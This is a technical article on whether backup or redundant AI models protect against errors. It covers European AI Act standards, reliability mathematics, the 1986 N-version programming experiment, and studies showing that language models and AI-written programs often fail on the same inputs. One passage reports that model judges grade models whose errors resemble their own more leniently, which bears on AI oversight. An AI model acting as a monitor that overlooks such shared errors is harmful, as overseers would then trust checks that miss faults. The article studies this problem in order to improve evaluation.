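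Neither the robustness table of Buscemi and colleagues nor these redundancy questions cover whether a backup model makes the same mistakes as the main one. The request to justify each choice comes closest. A recruitment firm that keeps a second company's language model as a backup could answer most of the questions well, with tested restores and plenty of capacity, even if the backup wrongly rejects the same candidates as the main model.

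### Where the European robustness standard stands

A harmonised standard would carry more weight than these documents because a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards for the Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. The draft series prEN 18229 covers robustness. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for experts from StandICT.eu, lists the five subjects that the series has to cover at the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

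The committee first planned two parts, with Part 2 covering both accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2025), still lists this combined part, whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. AESIA's guide also names Part 2 as the future basis for assessing robustness.

The series now has a separate part for each subject, with robustness in Part 5, but some catalogues still reflect the old plan. The German standards body's entry for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that describes transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* and a July overview from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), both give transparency as the title of Part 2, so DIN's title is almost certainly left over from the old plan. Part 1 now has a narrower scope, and iTeh Standards' *prEN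 18229-1* covers only logging.

| Part | Subject | Latest listed stage | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| 2 | Transparency | English draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
| 3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |

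Part 5 therefore has no public draft to show how the standard will treat redundancy. The committee may carry over text from the combined part, which would save time. It has less than sixteen months between the start of the project and 2 December 2027, when the duties begin for Annex III systems.

The standard may also be quite general. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the Act, argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance must stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. In its request, the Commission recognises that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from. The paper finds that the planned standards, which aim to cover all sectors, do not yet offer that much detail. The standard could therefore mention redundancy without helping a provider choose between a second server, a second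 model and a simple relay.

### Fallback in the risk-management draft

A backup also controls risk, so it falls under another draft standard, prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version released for comment in May, includes a hierarchy of risk controls and builds on established product-safety practice. Product-safety hierarchies usually put safer design first, protective measures second, and warnings and instructions last. Article 9 of the Act follows much the same order. A backup normally counts as a protective measure, so a provider should first try to remove the fault. For example, the bank with the currency bug should correct its code before considering a second scoring program.

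The draft also covers verifying risk controls, and defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been met. A provider that lists a second model as a control against wrong scores would need test results showing how many of the main model's errors the second model catches, rather than data on server uptime.

The draft requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify acceptable levels. Two makers of similar recruitment tools could therefore both follow the standard and reach different conclusions about whether they need a fallback. Providers must also take the state of the art into account, which limits how far their conclusions can differ.

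The progress of prEN 18228 suggests that the schedule for Part 5 will be tight. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finalised a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before public enquiry. Germany's comment period runs until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee will then still have comments to work through, eleven months after finalising the draft.

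### AI inside safety functions

Industries such as machinery and chemicals have separate standards for safety functions, the parts of a system that exist to prevent harm, such as the circuit that stops a press when a hand enters it. These standards largely rely on engineers being able to specify a safety function precisely and check the design against the specification. Learned components fit this approach badly because their behaviour comes from data.

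ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers AI that performs a safety function itself, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. For example, a machine-learning component that disconnects an overheating power line performs a safety function. If AI only balances the load between lines and a relay disconnects any that overheat, the safety function is conventional, and engineers can assess the relay with existing methods.

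The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods for achieving them. For Class III, they cannot yet do so. The report's control measures include supervision functions that keep the AI's behaviour within safe limits, ways to detect when to switch away from the AI, and redundancy with diverse components. The report goes further than AESIA's section on redundancy because it treats differences between the redundant channels as part of the design.

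TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing requirements in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on functional safety and AI systems, which Portail Qualité still listed as under development in July 2026. Both documents will be more useful to makers of grid monitors than to makers of CV rankers, because a safety relay cannot take over when a ranking is unfair.

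## Why a second copy of a model may add little

A second channel can greatly reduce failures if the two channels fail independently, meaning that a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in the other. Copies of the same model do not fail independently, and models that different teams build separately may not either. A second model adds less protection the more its errors overlap with those of the first.

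### Two channels and three

If two channels each fail on a proportion p of inputs, and their failures are independent, both fail on p² of inputs. With p at 1%, that is 0.01%. Two channels are enough when either can do the job alone, as when either of two computers can shut down a nuclear reactor.

If two channels disagree, their answers alone don't show which one is right. When the system has to give an answer, engineers therefore often use three channels and take the answer that at least two of them give. If each channel fails independently with probability p, the probability that two or three fail, and the vote with them, is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03% when p is 1%.

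Voting helps only when each channel is right more often than wrong. When p is 50%, the formula also gives 50%, so three channels are no better than one. When p is above 50%, three channels are worse than one because the majority is usually wrong.

### The beta factor

Hardware channels are not fully independent either, because some of their failures have a common cause. A literature review from Punnekkat at Mälardalen University describes the beta-factor model as the de facto model for such failures because IEC 61508, the general international standard on electronic safety systems, covers it.

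The model splits each channel's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fixed share β of the failures strikes all channels at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, strikes each channel independently. For a two-out-of-three vote, Börcsök, Schaefer and Ugljesa, in *Estimation and Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, give the failure probability as

3(1 − β)²Q² + βQ

The first term is the voting formula applied to independent failures, without its tiny cubic part. The second term covers common-cause failures, which voting cannot correct. If Q is 1% and β is 10%, the system fails with a probability of about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent channels. If Q is only 0.1%, the system's failure probability is about 0.01%, which is 34 times the independent figure. Common causes therefore matter more as the channels become more reliable. Extra channels shrink only the first term, so the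 failure probability never falls below βQ.

Börcsök and colleagues report that experts put β for hardware between 0.1% and 10%. If a plant has good maintenance records, engineers can estimate β from the share of failed devices that failed together with others. Otherwise they rely on judgement.

These hardware values do not apply to the errors of a learned component. Identical copies that always give the same output for the same input have a β of 1, so the first term disappears and the formula gives Q, which means three copies are wrong exactly as often as one.

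### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers faced the same problem with hand-written programs, whose faults recur in every copy. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. Many advocates assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment they described in full in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after difficulties in an earlier experiment, and were told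 not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A standard statistical test gave a value of 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

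On the same million inputs, program 3, from the University of Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325. That is more than a third of program 20's failures, even though the programmers worked on opposite sides of the country.

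The students had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the programs used limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. The two researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual faults more easily than common misconceptions.

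### The dispute

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment was not a fair test. They said that the programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, they had removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

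Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The two measures can differ widely. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs. Conversely, unrelated faults in different parts of two programs sometimes caused joint failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults of the 27 programs in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

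The criticism of the programmers is partly fair, because students with little professional experience wrote most of the programs. But the most experienced participant also made mistakes that overlapped with those of others. A NASA team led by Dave Eckhardt later tested 20 programs from four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the team, which included one of their critics, also found that the programs did not fail independently. The critics' experiment did not contradict this, because its published results included no test of independence.

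Despite both results, extra programs can improve reliability. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, while a group of three with voting failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, such a group would have failed only about once. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

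### How hard inputs cause joint failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already helped to explain why programs written by separate teams would have overlapping failures. Its model assumes that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of all the versions developers might write for a given task that would fail on x. θ is near 0 for an easy input and 1 for an input on which every version fails.

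A version picked at random fails on x with probability θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs the system receives gives its overall failure rate:

p = E[θ]

where E stands for the average. If developers produce two versions independently, both fail on a given x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging again gives the joint failure rate, E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

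E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result for independent channels. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it cannot be negative. Two independently developed versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered such equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

Two versions can tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams that built them never communicate. When the first version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the second version receives the same input. The probability that the second version also fails therefore rises from p, the average failure probability across inputs, to p + Var(θ)/p, where θ is the failure probability on a given input.

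In one example calculated by Eckhardt and Lee, each version failed 0.02% of the time on average, and voting among five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

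### A worked example

Suppose a bank's credit model answers yes or no, and 2% of applicants are self-employed people with irregular incomes. Each model the bank might train has an even chance of misjudging any of these applicants and never misjudges anyone else. So θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and a single model is wrong on 1% of applications.

Two models are both wrong on 0.5 × 0.5 × 2%, or 0.5%, of applications. That is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. With three models, the chance that a majority misjudges a self-employed applicant is 3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.5³, or 0.5, so the majority is wrong on 1% of all applications, the same as a single model. Five models, or 101, would give the same result, because when each model is equally likely to be right or wrong, so is the majority.

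The result depends on where the errors fall. In every row of the table below, a single model is wrong on 1% of inputs.

| Where a model can be wrong | Two models both wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, with a 1% chance | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% of inputs, with a 10% chance | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% of inputs, with a 50% chance | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% of inputs, with an 80% chance | 0.8% | 1.12% |
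| 1% of inputs, with certainty | 1% | 1% |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. The last row also describes identical copies of one model. In the row above it, voting makes the results worse because most models are wrong on the hard inputs and outvote the few that are right.

A bank can still benefit from a second model without having the models vote, if a loan officer reviews the applications on which they disagree. In the example, the first model misjudges 100 out of 10,000 applications on average, and the second model also misjudges 50 of those. The models disagree on 100 applications, 50 that only the first gets wrong and 50 that only the second gets wrong. If the loan officer decides these 100 cases correctly, the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 50. An identical copy would never disagree with the original, so all 100 errors would remain.

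### Different methods of development

The model of Eckhardt and Lee assumes that all versions come from the same kind of development. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that developers build with different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own measure of difficulty, θA or θB. The joint failure rate of one version from each method is then

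E[θAθB] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose the bank builds its second model from account transactions instead of application forms. The new model handles irregular incomes without trouble but has an even chance of misjudging anyone who has just opened an account. These people also make up 2% of applicants. If the two groups do not overlap, the models are never both wrong. If half of each group also belongs to the other, both models are wrong on 0.25% of applications. If the groups are identical, the figure returns to 0.5%. The models do as well as independent ones only if the groups overlap no more than they would by chance, which is 0.04% of all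 applicants.

A negative correlation is possible but hard to rely on. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one in another experiment, which they call rather contrived. They saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that a different method can produce a version so much less reliable that two versions from the better method fail together less often than one version from each method.

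Using different models instead of identical copies can even make a majority vote less accurate. For example, three models, A, B and C, might each be wrong on 1% of inputs. A and B are both wrong on 0.5% of inputs, A and C on a different 0.5%, and B and C on a third 0.5%. The majority is then wrong on 1.5% of inputs, while three identical copies of any one model would be wrong on only 1%.

### When wrong answers differ

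All these voting formulas count a vote as failed whenever a majority of versions is wrong. This is exact for a yes/no task, because all wrong versions give the same answer. When there are more possible answers, wrong versions may give different ones, and the voter can then detect that no answer has a majority.

Suppose each hard input in the worked example has one right answer and four wrong ones, and a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the four. At least two of the three models still err on half of the hard inputs, but two or more give the same wrong answer on only about 17% of them, or 0.34% of all inputs. On another 0.66% of all inputs, no answer has a majority, and the system can withhold its answer or ask a person. Real models would probably agree on a wrong answer more often, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

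One critic of the 1986 experiment argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when someone needs one has also failed. Both positions can be right, depending on the use. A railway system in Gothenburg compared two programs and switched the signals to red, a safe state, if the programs disagreed. A flight computer may have no safe state to switch to when its programs disagree.

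### What carries over to trained models

The mathematics also applies to trained models if a provider treats each training run, with its own random starting values or sample of data, as a new version. θ(x) is then the share of such models that are wrong on x. Littlewood and colleagues thought θ impractical to estimate for hand-written programs, because it would take many independently developed programs. Training a small credit model 50 times costs little, so a provider can find the inputs on which most versions fail. Additional programs have also become cheaper to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people now use language models to create many versions of a program from one specification, although versions from the same language model have, in a sense, the same author.

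The problem of hard inputs also applies to AI models. A blurred scan or a CV that omits an important job is difficult for almost any model, because changing the architecture cannot supply the missing information. Models also err more often than the programs in the 1986 experiment, which failed on average on 0.07% of inputs. Inputs that most versions get wrong may therefore be more common, and voting does harm on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee thought it was perhaps highly unlikely that redundant software would do worse than a single program.

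The assumption of independent development is much less plausible for trained models. Models from two suppliers may share training data, or both may be adaptations of the same large model. An error in the shared data or model can then affect both, so the joint failure rate on an input can be higher than θ(x)². In the bank example, suppose that half of the available datasets lead every model to misjudge the self-employed, and the other half lead none to. For these applicants θ is still 0.5, but two models trained on the same dataset are always right or wrong together. On average, both are then wrong on 1% of applications instead of 0.5%, and the second model adds nothing.

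An error in shared labels, the answers that models learn to reproduce, resembles a mistake in a program's specification. If past loan officers wrongly rejected self-employed applicants and the bank uses their decisions as labels, even very different models will learn to reject such applicants. The bank's tests will not reveal the error if they use the same decisions as correct answers. Knight and Leveson could check outputs against a trusted reference program, but a provider of recruitment software may have no agreed right answer to compare with.

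Different architectures or data sources correspond to the different methods in Littlewood and Miller's model. They may reduce the covariance, but the size of the reduction has to be measured on the models concerned. Shared testing can offset this reduction. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. A provider who tunes two models on the same test cases may face a similar trade-off, since weaknesses that those cases do not expose can remain in both.

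When a model chooses its outputs partly at random, each run counts as a version. Voting over several runs helps on inputs the model usually gets right, but it makes a wrong answer more likely on inputs the model usually gets wrong.

The formulas also assume that the mix of inputs stays the same. If a recession raises the share of self-employed applicants from 2% to 10%, the joint failure rate in the example rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, although neither model has changed.

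A provider can avoid most of these assumptions by running both models on the same realistic cases and counting how often they are wrong together, but the number of cases limits what this test can prove. By a calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give for any system, a provider needs about 4,600 cases without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 10,000, the rate at which two models with 1% error rates would be wrong together if their errors were independent, it needs about 46,000 cases, all with known right answers. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the much higher reliability that aircraft need.

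## How often different models fail together

Learned models from different developers tend to fail on the same inputs far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *FinGREAT* (2026), for example, tested how well language models classify passages of financial text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same. Independent errors at these rates would have overlapped on two or three passages.

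### Three measures of shared error

Both models in this pair are wrong on 27 of 483 inputs, a joint failure rate of 5.6%. Multiplying their individual error rates gives 0.5%, so they fail together about ten times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Error consistency measures how far two models are right and wrong on the same inputs, with a correction for accuracy. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain why it needs the correction. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance alone. At 50% accuracy, chance matches make up only 50%. The formula is

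k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed share of matching results and c_exp is the share that chance would produce. A k of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a k of 1 means that the models are wrong on exactly the same inputs. For Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, k is about 0.75.

Agreement when both models are wrong is how often two models give the same wrong answer on inputs that both get wrong. If each question has four options and models that err choose at random among the three wrong ones, the agreement is one third.

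For redundancy, the most important measure is the joint failure rate, the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. No rule for choosing between their answers can help on those inputs. If the system calls a person when the answers differ, it also matters how often the models agree when both are wrong. If both are wrong on 5% of inputs and agree in 60% of those cases, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of all inputs, and the system doesn't call anyone.

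Error consistency (k) is more useful for comparing pairs of models than for judging a backup. At a k of 0.44, two models that are each 90% accurate are both wrong on about 5% of inputs, while two that are each 99% accurate are both wrong on about 0.45%.

### Two studies of language models from 2025

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' published answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which provided 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the same measure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

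Some pairs of models made very similar errors. When a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A provider who bought one as a backup for the other could not have known from the company names that the models shared these errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Part of this correlation may come from the labels, because if the human rater misjudges a CV, all the models that rate it correctly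 appear to err in the same direction.

In a simulated job market, up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate, but it suggests that a second CV ranker would reject many of the same people as the first.

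Goel and colleagues extended error consistency into a measure they call CAPA. It uses the probability a model assigns to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

The researchers also tested models as judges of free-text answers, which is close to using a second model to check the first. Nine judges decided whether the answers of 39 other models were right, without seeing the correct answers. All nine were more lenient towards models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B scored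 higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Whether more capable models err more alike

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On HELM, their statistical model predicts that two models of average accuracy will agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that two models one standard deviation more accurate will agree on about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the corresponding rise is only about 5 percentage points.

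The questions may partly explain why more accurate models make more similar errors. Accurate models err mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend.

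*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined both studies on the same two leaderboards. It used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. After the paper allowed for question difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

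Jo and colleagues' second experiment weakens that result. When they estimated question difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so it counts a question as hard when all the models share a blind spot. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether hard questions or shared blind spots explained the HELM results. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any correlation.

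A provider can tell whether a backup works without settling this dispute, because the backup is wrong in both cases. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make independently developed versions fail together. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the models share a gap in their training, a model with different training may avoid the error, but if the input lacks necessary information, the provider has to obtain it.

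*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because these models avoided simple mistakes that several weaker ones made. More capable models did err more alike on the multiple-choice tests in the 2025 studies, by the measures those studies used, but the programming result shows that this is not a general rule. The overlap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shows that two leading models of 2026 can share most of their errors, though one pair cannot establish a trend.

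Models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often if each makes fewer mistakes overall. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 20% of inputs, and each shares 40% of its errors with the other. Both are then wrong on 8% of inputs. If two newer models are each wrong on 5% of inputs and share 80% of their errors, both are wrong on 4%. The newer pair is safer, but its second model is right where the first is wrong on only 1% of inputs, compared with 12% for the older pair.

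### Voting among programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) updated the experiment with 27 student programs by giving the same missile-interceptor specification to coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 candidate programs, of which 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, at least two of the 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

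A single program failed on 387.44 inputs on average. The researchers then had every possible group of three programs vote, which reduced the average to 130.99. If the programs had failed independently, the group average would have been about 0.3. Voting therefore removed two thirds of the failures, compared with more than 99.9% if failures had been independent. In the 1986 experiment, voting removed about 95% of failures.

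One very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting handles such an outlier well because the other two programs in the group outvote it.

Ron and colleagues found that 68% of the groups (11,844 of 17,296) never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs (27 of 48). The difference between the raw counts is much larger because there were far more groups than programs.

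The published counts fit a simple explanation for why some groups failed: 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, so any group with at least two of them fails on all 419. Programs from different agent systems and all three programming languages shared these failures. The usual mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

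Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It does protect against choosing one unusually bad program, but the vote did not correct the mistake that 18 programs shared. Longer testing would have been a better defence. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but only about a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000.

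In a study of a wider range of tasks, Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs passed every test for their problem. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

To measure how much shared failures reduced the benefit of voting, the researchers divided the actual gain by the gain voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 43% of that potential gain with three programs and 44% with five. When a single model had written all the programs in a group, the shares were only 27% and 24%.

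Groups from a single model were still more reliable in absolute terms, at 92% for three programs against 90% for mixed groups, because the strongest models had more programs left after filtering and so supplied more of the single-model groups. Mixing did not make up for a weaker model either. The best combination of two models reached 97%, while the strongest model, GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone.

The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. A vote among such programs can still help if they fail on different inputs, but the provider cannot assume that their failures will also differ on inputs the tests did not include.

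### Panels of three or more models

Developers often have several language models grade the same answer and take the majority verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in total, where independence predicted less than one item. The loss of information can be expressed as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

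where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a ρ of 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten was worth 3.51 independent judges, even when its verdict was unanimous.

The formula also applies to numerical predictions if the models' errors are equally large. Averaging n models then reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging n_eff independent ones would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three of them would be equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5 independent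 forecasters.

With more than two models, failure rates for pairs are not enough to work out how often the whole panel fails. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 3% of inputs and each pair is wrong together on 1%. If every pair fails on the same 1% of inputs, all three models fail together on that 1%, and a majority vote is also wrong on 1%. If each pair fails on a different 1%, the three models never all fail together, but a majority vote is wrong on 3%. The provider therefore has to count the failures of the complete system under the voting rule it will use.

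Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same problem. On a set of mathematics problems, this happened in 17 of 330 cases (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Because there were only 17 such cases, the observed rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 8%.

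When Chen gave the models graduate-level science questions without answer options, they all failed on the same 12.7% of questions. Joint failure was rarer with options, presumably because at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together in ordinary use.

Even when one model has the right answer, the system has to identify it. In a pool of 15 models tested on a mixture of easier questions, the best model was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one model was right 96.7% of the time. Chen built several programs to choose the most suitable model for each question, but the most successful closed only about 9% of that gap.

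### What makes models fail differently

Engineers combined learned models long before large language models existed. A random forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. A deep ensemble combines several neural networks with the same design but different random starting values. Both methods reduce errors from chance in training, but not errors that every member learns from the same data.

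Changing the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, can noticeably change a model's errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, whereas exact copies would have a correlation of 1 and different models had a mean of 0.24. Judging may be unusually sensitive to the seed because many comparisons are close and a small change can alter the verdict. In the programming tasks, repeated attempts by one model were much less useful than a mixture of models.

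Architecture has a less consistent effect. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on small photographs. Two convolutional networks, a design for processing images, made similar errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other kinds of model. On house prices, the errors of random forests and two other methods had correlations above 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by only about 15%. Li and colleagues used small training sets and did not optimise accuracy, so the figures may differ for finished products. For language models, Goel and colleagues concluded from a preliminary analysis that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors diverse.

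Training data is harder to keep separate, because developers of large models often draw on the same public text and images. Li and colleagues adapted the same pre-trained image models to different tasks and found that a model that did badly on one task tended to do badly on the others. Two products built on the same foundation model can therefore share its weaknesses. But the experiment compared average error rates, so it does not show how often two models fail on the same input.

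Li and colleagues also trained eight versions of a house-price model, each without one of the input variables. Their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strongest between versions that lacked only a minor variable and kept location and income, the most informative variables.

A second model that receives radar data but still relies mainly on the same camera image as the first will probably often be wrong when the first is. A model that uses radar alone can keep working in fog that obscures the camera's view. The camera and radar models may still both miss a kind of obstacle that was absent from their training data, and the provider would have to measure how often that happens.

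The table ranks the sources of diversity roughly from least to most useful. The order is partly a judgement, because the studies used different tasks and measures.

| What differs | Measured result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Voting among three programs captured 44% of the available gain, against 41% with one prompt style | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Developer | Error correlation was 0.46 across model families and 0.53 within them; on harder questions, 0.38 and 0.40 | Chen |
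| Programming language | Voting captured 44% of the available gain, against 37% with one language | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Random seed | Error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, where exact copies would have 1 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| Model | Voting captured 44% of the available gain, against 27% with one model | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Input data or sensor | Correlation stayed moderate to strong when models shared most inputs; separate sensors not measured | Li and colleagues |

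Using a model from a different developer ranks low because that model often has much the same weaknesses. It still protects the provider against an outage or a cancelled contract at one supplier.

### What a provider can claim for a second model

A provider can claim that a second model keeps the service running if the provider has tested the switch to that model and knows how accurate it is. To claim that the second model also protects against wrong answers, the provider needs to test both models on the same inputs. Separate accuracy figures and a difference in brand or architecture are not sufficient evidence.

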